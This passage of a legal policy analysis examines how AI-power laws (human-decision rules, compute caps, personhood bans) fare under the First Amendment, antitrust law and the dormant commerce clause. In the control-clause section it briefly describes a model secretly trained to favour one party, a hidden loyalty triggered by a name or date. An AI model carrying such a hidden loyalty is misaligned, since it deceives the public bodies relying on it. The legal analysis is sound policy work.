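In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court rejected the Associated Press's claim that the First Amendment protected it from antitrust law. The AP, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, had barred its members from selling news to non-members and let them obstruct applications from rival papers in their own cities. The federal government sued under the Sherman Act, an antitrust law. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution protects freedom to publish but not "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

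An AI developer therefore can't escape antitrust law just because its models produce speech. If several developers agreed to withhold their models from a start-up that competed with one of them, they would be in much the same position as AP. But the ruling concerned an agreement among competitors, and the Court stressed that the order against AP did not force anyone to publish anything. The ruling does not support a rule about what a dominant developer's model must say.

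In 1992 Congress required cable television companies to carry local broadcast stations on up to a third of their channels. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that cable companies are speakers, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny because the rule did not depend on what the stations broadcast. A cable company controlled the wire into its subscribers' homes and could silence a station by dropping it. The Court called public access to many sources of information a government purpose "of the highest order", but it wanted evidence that local stations were in danger. It upheld the rule five to four in 1997, after another 18 months of fact-finding.

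A phone maker that allows only its own AI assistant on its phones looks a little like the cable companies in *Turner*, and a state could cite that case to defend a law requiring it to offer rival assistants. The comparison is weaker for chatbots in general, because a user who dislikes one can quickly open another. *Turner* lets the state protect the number of independent sources but not balance their opinions, which would conflict with the bar on equalising voices.

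The most recent of the main precedents is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless the app was free of Chinese control, which meant its owner, ByteDance, had to sell. TikTok had 170 million American users, and the company and some of its users objected that the law amounted to a ban on their speech. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It noted that the challengers had cited no case in which it had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' data and TikTok could not have avoided the law by showing different videos. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the First Amendment plainly applied but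 agreed with the result.

Under the ruling, the government did not have to show that China had already used TikTok's data, because legislators sometimes have to "forecast future events" before complete evidence exists. Laws against slow harms need the same kind of allowance. However, the Court was also deferring to Congress on national security and foreign policy, and a state legislature that limited the size of an American company could not expect the same deference.

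In TikTok v. Garland, the U.S. Supreme Court emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of its decision. It found that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone, and so avoided the government's other justification, that China might secretly change what users saw. Justice Neil Gorsuch was pleased that the Court had not endorsed that justification, since what one person calls covert manipulation another may call editorial discretion. A drafter should therefore base an ownership rule on security, competition or dependence on one supplier, and make sure that committee reports and speeches give the same reasons. If legislators keep saying that a company's models might sway voters, a court could apply strict scrutiny even though the text never mentions politics.

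### What antitrust law reaches

Federal antitrust law covers agreements that restrain competition, unlawful ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A developer that bought its closest rival, or paid cloud companies not to serve a rival, could face a lawsuit. But a developer that won 90 percent of the market because its model was better would not be breaking the law. The Supreme Court said in 1920 that mere size is not an offence, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a lawful monopolist may charge monopoly prices. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) cites the Court's reasoning in *Trinko* that heavy intervention could discourage companies from investing in useful infrastructure.

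Antitrust law also barely addresses political power. Courts look for harm to competition, which usually means higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. A developer that supplied every court in a state with cheap, excellent software might have enormous influence over justice without harming competition. Antitrust law is even less suited to addressing gradual disempowerment. If five developers compete fiercely to automate insurance claims, the market is healthy by antitrust standards, but that competition may cause people to lose their say over claims sooner.

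Antitrust law could block some remedies. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain jointly with AI companies over the use of their work, to offset those companies' power. Competitors who set terms together risk breaking antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for safe harbours. Developers that want to slow down together have a similar problem. A lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is only an allegation, but a drafter who wants developers to show restraint together would be wise to include an exemption. Congress can grant one directly. A state can sometimes protect private agreements that it authorises and actively supervises.

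Legislatures can go further than antitrust law by passing statutes that limit companies' size or separate lines of business. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations, finding no due-process violation even though the law forced some of them out of the retail business.

### California's limits on automated dismissals

California has already enacted part of the human-decision clause. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or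 finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system, and the employee may ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The law covers state and local government as well as private employers. The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 100 people might owe only $50,000 in civil penalties.

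The law's history suggests that policy concerns, more than constitutional doctrine, determined its scope. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. He complained of "unfocused notification requirements" for harmless tools and wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, as The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains. Legislators narrowed the second bill further by removing workers' right to sue and the rules on "deactivation" (cutting a worker off from a platform such as a ride-hailing app), according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

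The second change left the law's wording inconsistent. One section makes the employer prove that it complied once somebody shows that it used an automated system for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", but elsewhere the law refers to disciplinary or *termination* decisions. An employer that dismissed someone could argue that the burden of proof never shifted to it. However, the same statutory sentence also mentions termination, and a court might well treat "deactivation" as a drafting error.

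Other California laws from the same session apply similar rules to particular professions. Hospitals and clinics must not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, and lawyers must not hand core work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. SB 951 comes close to part (a) of the report clause. According to The National Law Review, employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff must say if automation is wholly or substantially the cause, how many employees it affects and which job functions they are automating. The state will publish summaries.

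### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several states have dealt with control more abstractly, by declaring that an AI system cannot be a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) stops any governmental entity from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. The same chapter (Utah Legislature, 2024) defines legal personhood as a person's legal rights and obligations, so an AI system in Utah can neither own a house nor owe a debt.

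North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Oklahoma's House approved one 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. The bill's sponsors worried about chatbots on ballots and robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

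These bans face few constitutional obstacles, because they govern whom the state recognises and do not restrict speech. They also don't settle whether the First Amendment protects a model's output, since developers and users, not the model, would claim that protection. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has nevertheless challenged Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a state court to declare the law vague and unconstitutional.

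The bans would stop an AI system from owning shares or holding a company in its own name, but not from exercising control through somebody else. A company is already a legal person, and nothing in the Idaho or Utah provisions prevents its directors from doing whatever an AI system recommends. If a state requires a chief executive to be human, someone can hold the title and forward the system's instructions. California keeps responsibility with people more directly. According to the National Law Review, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously.

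The Regulatory Review calls the bans premature and too categorical because researchers are still studying whether AI systems could have minds. It also says the bans close the question permanently, but this is an overstatement because a later legislature can repeal them. For a drafter concerned with power, the more serious weakness is that the bans do not restrict the delegation of decisions to AI systems.

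### Testing the human-decision clause

The human-decision clause requires people to make the final decisions on dismissal, benefits and prosecution. Dismissing an employee is conduct, even though the employer does it with words, and the clause still lets the employer read any recommendation, so a court would probably apply rational-basis review and uphold the clause. A notice like California's raises a compelled-speech question, but it states a fact about the employer's own conduct.

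The clause needs to define "final", and a drafter can borrow the test of prior human review from the earlier redraft on insurance claims. California's "primarily" is harder to apply when a manager considers both a score and a colleague's opinion. The word will probably still survive a vagueness challenge, because the penalties are civil and an employer in doubt can have someone check the decision and give the employee the notice.

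States have clear legal authority to instruct their own agencies and cities. The Constitution already requires some safeguards in benefits decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. Rules for prosecutors could face objections in states whose constitutions give elected prosecutors independent powers, but those objections would be based on state law.

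A more practical objection to requiring human decisions is that the human may just approve whatever the system proposes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Doctors formally made the final decisions, so a clause requiring only a person's signature would not have changed how the claims were handled.

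SB 947 does a little better, since the reviewer has to corroborate the output. PYMNTS reports that a manager will need other evidence, such as performance reviews, but the text also accepts the data that the system itself used. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends dismissing a worker because a faulty scanner recorded her as idle for three hours. A reviewer who looks at the same scanner log will find that it supports the recommendation. A stricter version would read:

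> The reviewer must have authority to reject the system's recommendation, must examine evidence the system did not use, and must record reasons. In one case in twenty, chosen at random, the reviewer must decide before seeing the recommendation.

The random cases would let an agency measure how much its reviewers defer to the system. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year, and reviewers disagree with the system in 20 percent of the 500 random cases they decide before seeing its recommendation. If they were equally independent in the other 9,500, they would reject about 1,900 recommendations. If they reject only 95, most reviewers are probably just approving what the system recommends. The statute could then require more time per case, or stop the office from using the system until the gap closes.

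Drafting the law this way has drawbacks. Proper review takes time, which removes much of the reason for buying the system, and reviewers make mistakes and have prejudices. No wording can guarantee that they will still think carefully after thousands of cases. But this is an objection to careless review, which a legislature can regulate without facing any new constitutional obstacle.

A larger gap is that the clause protects people from particular automated decisions, but the loss of influence comes mostly from work that people no longer do. Under the clause, an employer could have a manager carefully approve the dismissal of its whole claims department, one person at a time, and then let an AI system decide every claim. To cover that loss of influence, a legislature would have to add more classes of decision, as the fourth stage of the general-duty redraft did.

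### Testing the control clause

Part (a) of the control clause bars anyone from supplying a public body with a model built to serve an undisclosed person. It covers, for example, a contractor that sells a city a permit system and secretly trains it to favour one property developer's applications. The First Amendment is a weak defence for the contractor, since a buyer may specify what it is buying and the law has long punished suppliers who deceive their customers. The words "built to serve" are too loose, because every model follows its developer's policies to some extent. A tighter version would be:

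> No one may knowingly supply a public body with a model trained or instructed to favour any person's interests over the body's lawful instructions, unless the contract names that person.

This version should survive a legal challenge. Violations may be difficult to prove, because a hidden loyalty can stay inactive until a particular name or date appears. This version also doesn't cover the head of a tax authority who uses an obedient system against political opponents, because he is the disclosed user. A state could address this through its purchasing rules, by requiring the system to record who ordered each tax audit and giving an independent auditor access to the records.

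Part (b) is more ambitious and caps anyone's share of frontier computing capacity. Developers would cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. Chips are arguably to AI what ink and paper are to newspapers. But Minnesota had singled out the press, and because of an exemption, the publishers of only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything in the tax's first year. A cap that covers all frontier computing, including chips that companies use for drug design or weather forecasts, looks much less like a rule about speech. If its purpose is to avoid dependence on one supplier, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

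A cap on a company's share of a country's frontier chips creates a notice problem because that share depends on what everyone else owns. Suppose the country has 10 million frontier chips and the cap is 25 percent. A company with 2.4 million complies. If a rival then retires 1 million chips, the same company holds almost 27 percent and breaks the law without doing anything. An agency could solve this by publishing a count once a year and applying it for the following twelve months.

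The cap could also lead to claims under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. When a rule limits how owners use their property without seizing it, courts consider how much money the owners lose, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and what kind of interference it is. A company that had to sell half its data centres within six months would have a serious argument. A company that merely couldn't buy more would have a poor one. Even a successful claim usually leads to compensation, so it would make the cap expensive rather than void. American banking law has a model that avoids most of the trouble. Since 1994 it has generally barred a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined group would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits, but the bank may pass 10 percent by attracting customers.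 A similar rule for AI would read:

> No company may acquire another company's frontier computing capacity if it would then hold more than 25 percent of the national total in the agency's latest yearly count.

The limit's weakness is that the largest developers can still grow by building data centres and buying new chips. A legislature could extend the limit to new construction, and the takings claim would still be fairly weak. But that would stop investment that might benefit everyone, and four companies with 25 percent each could still own everything.

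A law that names the companies it regulates could be challenged as a bill of attainder, a law by which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial. The Constitution forbids both Congress and the states from passing such laws, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether corporations can rely on the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* notes that the federal appeals court in Washington rejected all of TikTok's constitutional challenges, including its attainder and takings claims. The Supreme Court considered only the speech claim, and it warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A threshold that applies to any company that crosses it is safer than naming companies, though a threshold that only one company could ever cross might still be seen as singling out that company. A state that adopted a cap would also have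 to consider its effects on interstate commerce.

### Power inside the federal government

No state can apply any of these clauses to a federal agency. The Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states may not control the federal government's operations. The rule covers even small matters, and in 1920 the Court overturned Maryland's conviction of a postal worker who had driven a mail truck without a state driving licence. A state therefore cannot require the federal tax authority to put a person in charge of audits.

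States may generally apply ordinary laws to federal contractors, but in *United States v. Washington* (2022) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out people who worked for the federal government at a nuclear site. A state could therefore forbid hidden loyalties in every AI model sold within its borders, but it could not limit the ban to models sold to federal agencies. Federal law would displace even the general ban where the two conflicted. SB 947 avoids part of this conflict by exempting uses of automated systems that federal law or contracts on defence, space or aircraft reasonably require.

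That leaves Congress to address concentration inside the federal government. It can write both the human-decision clause and part (a) of the control clause into the laws on federal benefits, employment and procurement. Applying them to prosecution would be harder, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court described decisions about which crimes to investigate and prosecute as belonging exclusively to the executive branch. A president might argue that this includes deciding how far to rely on AI. Congress could instead try refusing to fund AI systems used for those decisions. A president who benefits from the systems could veto either the clauses or the funding restriction, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

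## Keeping a state law within the dormant commerce clause

A state legislature that adopts any of the five clauses must also respect the markets of other states. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long read into that power a limit on state laws called the dormant commerce clause. The limit applies even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. It does not bind Congress, which can lift it for a whole industry by statute.

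### Discrimination, excessive burdens and reach into other states

A state may not favour its own businesses over rivals from elsewhere. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, recounts a 1976 case in which Mississippi refused milk from a Louisiana dairy because Louisiana had not agreed to accept Mississippi's milk in return. Mississippi had found no fault with the milk, and the Supreme Court struck down the rule. A state law that recognised AI safety audits only from states that recognised its own would risk being struck down too.

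A law does not discriminate merely because every company it burdens comes from another state. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court found that Maryland could bar oil producers from running petrol stations, even though the state had no oil producers and the law therefore burdened only out-of-state companies. The Court reasoned that the clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms or ways of doing business. The ruling helps states such as Illinois, where few frontier developers have their headquarters.

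Courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to even-handed laws. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona before shipping them, which would have forced the company to build a $200,000 plant it did not need. The Supreme Court held that such a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", and it struck down Arizona's order. A state law requiring the reviewers under the human-decision clause to work in the state would closely resemble that order.

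The remaining rule limits a state's control over business in other states, known as its extraterritorial reach. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer merchants affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. The Court said that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affects the state. It also told judges to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, an essay by Farlow, a law student, applies this reasoning to AI developers, who could face inconsistent rules in states too large to abandon.

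The Supreme Court has rejected a literal reading of *Healy*, which would threaten any state law that changes how a company in another state trains a model.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Ross*

In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the compliance cost initially fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farming organisations sued, estimating that the law would raise production costs by 9.2 percent, or about $13 a pig, and require $290 million to $348 million of new investment. They lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023, edited by Barnett and Blackman).

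The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, since it treated Californian farmers the same way. They argued instead that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, explained that *Healy* and two older cases concerned states that had deliberately tied their prices to those in other states to take away outsiders' competitive advantages. Nearly every state law has some effect outside the state, so a rule against such effects would cast doubt on many laws that everyone accepts.

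The justices then split over the *Pike* test, disagreeing about whether judges can weigh a moral benefit against a financial cost and whether the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
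| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | To let the *Pike* claim continue |

*Pike* survives because six justices thought that judges could do the weighing. Five justices thought that the burden was substantial, but only four held both views, so the producers lost five to four. In industry analyses of the case, the investment firm a16z and the law firm Arnold & Porter both say that a majority found the burden too small, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. A challenger with better evidence of harm to the national market could still get further than the pork producers did.

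Some of the extraterritoriality rule survives too. A state still may not tie its prices to prices elsewhere. In a footnote in *Ross*, the Court also allowed for cases like *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which it struck down an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated share sales between people in other states. The Court suggested that such cases may really concern the territorial limits of each state's authority, which the Constitution protects in other ways. Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed three other constitutional clauses that opponents of a law like Proposition 12 could invoke.

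### Minnesota's drug-price law

The main case a state has lost since *Ross* is *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), from the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on generic drugs sold to consumers in the state, such as an increase of more than $30 on a month's supply. The ban applied only to manufacturers, who usually sell to national wholesalers and do not control where their drugs end up. Neither the manufacturers in the suit nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies.

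Minnesota conceded that its drug price law could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a distributor in New Jersey if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit held that the law probably violated the dormant commerce clause, even though Minnesota had not discriminated, because it controlled the price of sales wholly outside the state. The court refused to rehear the case in August 2025 and gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

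Besides the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court struck down a similar law, from Maryland, in 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). While the Minnesota case was pending, a lawyer wrote to the Eighth Circuit that a trial judge in California had just relied on the dormant commerce clause to reject a state ban on certain settlement agreements (Jay, 2025).

A developer could try to extend this reasoning to AI. Suppose a California developer licenses a model to a software company in Texas, which builds it into a product and sells the product to a clinic in New York. A New York law regulating the licence would resemble Minnesota's, while one regulating the sale to the clinic or the clinic's use of the product would look more like Proposition 12.

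The precedent is limited, though, because it upheld a preliminary injunction, concerned prices, and does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

### The case against the frontier statutes

The fullest argument that these laws are vulnerable comes from employees of a16z, a venture capital firm with investments in AI companies. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) point out that pork farmers could respond to Proposition 12 by changing all their farms, keeping separate herds for California, or no longer selling there. An AI developer may have only the first option, changing what it does everywhere. Once it publishes an open model, anyone can download it and use it in New York, even if the licence forbids that. A safety framework describes how the company handles one model everywhere, so the company cannot write a version for New York alone.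 A developer that gives its model away also cannot raise its price to cover the cost of complying.

Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that the local benefits are large, because safety protocols and disclosures create paperwork without directly stopping anyone from causing harm. They add that small companies would suffer most, but they were writing about the RAISE Act before amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The heavier duties in the current statutes fall only on large developers, so the objection about small companies mostly no longer applies.

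Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a more cautious memo that the law firm wrote at the request of the American Innovators Network, an industry group. The firm argues that after *Ross*, compliance costs alone will not defeat a law. A challenger has a better chance if companies cannot avoid the law by leaving the state or making a separate product for that state, if they cannot pass on the cost, or if consumers in other states bear an unusually large share of it. The firm thinks a North Dakota law on AI development outside the state could be vulnerable. But it concedes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders, and that a *Pike* claim is unlikely to succeed where a company can block users by location.

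Frazier, whose paper the libertarian Cato Institute published, argues that frontier models need uniform rules, as railways did, because a developer cannot train a different model for each state and the strictest state's rules would end up applying in all of them. The comparison is to *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so railways had to break them up on the way into Arizona and reassemble them on the way out.

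The comparison with the railway cases would be strong against a law dictating how developers train their models. It is weaker against laws that mainly require documents, and weaker still while California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. If only one state added structural harms, the definitions would no longer match, but most developers would face an extra duty rather than contradictory ones. In *Ross*, Gorsuch also distinguished the railway cases from laws on ordinary goods such as pork.

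### The case for the frontier statutes

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), a blog essay that names no funder, makes the best case that state AI laws will survive. It responds to President Trump's December 2025 executive order against such laws and traces much of the doubt about them to *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, an early web case in which a federal trial judge struck down New York's restrictions on adult material online. The judge reasoned that publishers could not tell which readers were in New York, so obeying the state's law meant changing the site for everyone.

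Companies can now find out where their users are and switch features on or off by state. The Supreme Court acknowledged how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Harvard essay concludes that a challenger will need concrete evidence that it cannot comply state by state. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, as the essay admits, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. The argument also fits user-facing services better than the underlying models, because a developer can switch off a feature in Illinois but cannot undo part of a model's training only for that state.

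Some opponents of state regulation agree that courts have become less willing to help them. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which describes itself as a nonprofit and nonpartisan research organisation, complained in comments to the Justice Department that large states impose their preferences on the whole country, and urged the department to sue. Yet it described "a clear trend of judicial reticence" after *Ross* and advised the department to rely mainly on federal statutes that displace state law. Frazier likewise says it is unclear how useful the dormant commerce clause remains for challenging state regulation, and proposes his own doctrine, which no court has adopted.

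xAI argued in its suit against Colorado's AI Act that the law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). No court appears to have decided such a claim against an AI law. Under current precedent, the existing frontier AI statutes would probably survive one, since they mostly require large companies to disclose how they manage risks from products they sell nationwide.

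### Why diffuse harms make the balance worse

Adding diffuse harms to a state law creates a problem that California's pork law did not have, because *Pike* counts only local benefits. In *MITE*, the Supreme Court said that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting out-of-state shareholders. If a New York law slows the loss of human influence across the country, a court applying *Pike* strictly would count only the benefit to New Yorkers. The cost of compliance may still fall on the whole country, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

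Legislators can make this worse by claiming that their laws benefit people outside the state. Frazier quotes Alex Bores, the New York sponsor of the RAISE Act, as saying the bill would protect people in the "city, state, country, and world". That is a good reason to vote for it, but in a *Pike* case only the benefits within New York would count in the law's favor.

Laws on catastrophes face the same difficulty, though less severely. An engineered pandemic would still kill an enormous number of people in a single state, and nobody would dispute that those deaths were a harm. A slow national shift in power has a smaller effect on any one state, and it is easier to dispute whether that effect is a harm.

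### A worked example

Suppose a state with 12 percent of the country's population, about California's share, passes a law to keep people involved in important decisions. Suppose also, using invented figures, that developers spend $300 million a year to comply and that the law prevents $1 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over the country's population. The country gains a net $700 million a year, but the state can claim only 12 percent of the avoided harm, or $120 million, which is less than half the cost.

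If *C* is the yearly cost, *s* is the state's share of the population and *H* is the national harm avoided each year, the local benefit is *s* × *H*. It equals the cost when

*H* = *C* / *s* = $300 million / 0.12 = $2.5 billion.

So a law that prevents between $300 million and $2.5 billion of harm is good for the country but counts as a net loss in this calculation. A smaller state, with 4 percent of the population, would break even only if the law prevented $7.5 billion of harm.

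A state might object that a burden on its own residents is not a burden on interstate commerce. If its residents bear 12 percent of the cost, the remaining $264 million still counts, and the break-even point drops slightly, to $2.2 billion.

Limiting the law to use within the state makes much more difference. Suppose $30 million of the cost is fixed, because developers need lawyers and software however widely the law applies, and the other $270 million depends on how many people the law covers. The total cost falls to $62.4 million. The local benefit stays at $120 million if all the harm to residents comes from use inside the state. If half comes from use elsewhere, which the law no longer reaches, the benefit falls to $60 million.

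| Version of the law | Cost that counts | Local benefit | Break-even national harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies nationwide | $300 million | $120 million | $2.5 billion |
| Applies nationwide, costs to residents excluded | $264 million | $120 million | $2.2 billion |
| Applies to in-state use, which causes all the harm to residents | $62.4 million | $120 million | $520 million |
| Applies to in-state use, which causes half the harm to residents | $62.4 million | $60 million | $1.04 billion |

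Break-even is the amount of harm the nationwide law would have to prevent across the country for the state's local benefit to equal the cost. The last two rows cover two different kinds of structural harm. A local rule can prevent most of the harm to a state's homeowners when insurers hand claims decisions to AI, because that harm comes from decisions about their own homes. But when one company gains power over the whole economy, residents are harmed by sales their state cannot regulate.

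A state law can survive even if its burden on interstate commerce exceeds its local benefits, because the burden must be *clearly* excessive to invalidate the law. The Supreme Court has never specified a ratio, and a court might well tolerate $300 million of cost against $120 million of benefit.

*Ross* gives judges several reasons to avoid weighing a law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits. Three justices thought that no court could compare money with Californians' moral interest in how farmers treat pigs. They would presumably say the same about people's influence over their institutions, which also has no price. Sotomayor and Kagan would weigh the two only after a challenger had shown a substantial burden, which they thought the pork producers had not done.

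The justices' split also gives a state a reason not to put a dollar figure on its law's benefits. Justice Amy Coney Barrett believed the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, and said she would have let them continue if the costs and benefits could have been compared. A state that defended its law purely in dollars would remove her objection. She and the four justices who wanted the *Pike* claim to continue would then form a majority, if all five took the same view of the new law. The challenger would still have to prove its case at trial, but the state would have lost its easiest way to win.

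A legislature would do better to describe a real but nonfinancial local benefit, such as a resident's ability to have a person reconsider the loss of a job or home.

### Tying the clauses to the state

The general-duty clause has no territorial limit. Read literally, it would stop a Texas company from deploying a model in Texas. A court might read a limit into it, but the drafter can supply one:

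> This Act applies to a model only where a person in this state buys, licenses or uses it. A developer is not liable for a use in this state that it did not authorise and took reasonable steps to prevent.

The second sentence gives developers a way to leave the market, which Perault and Ramaswamy say they lack. The developer of an open model could forbid its use in the state and block downloads from within it. Some people would get around the block, but the developer would still have complied. The drawback is that a model can keep spreading in a state after its developer has officially left the market.

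Several of the earlier redrafts also need wording that limits them to the state. The limit on automated insurance decisions already covers only claims "in this state", but its safe harbour requires a developer over the limit to stop accepting new home insurers as customers anywhere. The developer could then not sign up an insurer in Ohio because of claims in the enacting state. Adding "for claims on homes in this state" to the safe harbour solves the problem, and the provision on insurers' yearly reports needs the same words.

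In 1945 Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which lets states regulate the business of insurance without being limited by the dormant commerce clause. The Act should easily cover a duty on insurers to report how they decide claims. It might not cover a limit on the AI developers who supply insurers, since those companies do not sell insurance, and it does not cover laws about credit or employment decisions.

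The redraft's report clause would require a developer to report the share of its national revenue that comes from its ten largest customers, since a figure limited to one state would reveal little about dependence. This is probably less risky than it looks, because publishing a national figure doesn't oblige the company to behave differently in other states. California's climate law SB 253 also requires companies to report emissions from outside the state. In 2025, the trial judge in the challenge to that law dismissed the business groups' dormant commerce clause claim.

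The human-decision clause is easy to limit to in-state activity. It can cover dismissals of employees who work in the state and decisions by the state's own agencies, and large employers already follow different employment rules in different states. A territorial limit would also help the persuasion clause, since developers can detect where users are, but it would not address that clause's free-speech problem.

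Part (a) of the control clause, on hidden loyalties in government systems, is safe if the state writes it into its own contracts. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that the dormant commerce clause does not restrict a state acting as a buyer, so a state may choose whom to buy from, as a private company may.

Part (b) is much harder to keep local. If Illinois enacted the earlier redraft on acquisitions of computing capacity, it could block a Texas company from buying data centres in Virginia. Such a law would be very close to the takeover law in *MITE*, and a court would probably strike it down. A cap on chips inside the state would be safer but nearly useless, because the company could build across the border.

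A state could instead regulate who may sell there:

> No company that holds more than 25 percent of national frontier computing capacity may sell or license a model in this state.

This resembles the Maryland law in *Exxon*, which applied to oil producers wherever they produced their oil. The company could reduce its holdings or leave the state's market. But if California passed such a law, a company might have to break itself up nationwide to keep its Californian customers. The four justices who wanted the pork case to continue would probably see that as a substantial burden, and a challenger would also argue that the law really targets the ownership of data centres elsewhere. No court has decided whether a state may impose such a requirement. Congress could impose the cap directly without raising the question.

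## Federal preemption and the withdrawal of Colorado's AI Act

Congress can exempt a state law from the dormant commerce clause, but it can also displace the law with federal law, which is called preemption. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to use preemption against state AI laws. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", was an early target. xAI and the federal government challenged it in court in April 2026, and Colorado replaced it in May, before it had taken effect.

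### What the 2024 Act required

Discrimination by an AI system is often a diffuse harm because it may be visible only in aggregate data. Suppose a bank's system approves 60 percent of loan applications from men and 54 percent of those from equally qualified women. If 10,000 women apply, about 600 are denied a loan because of the gap, but none can tell from her rejection letter that she is one of them.

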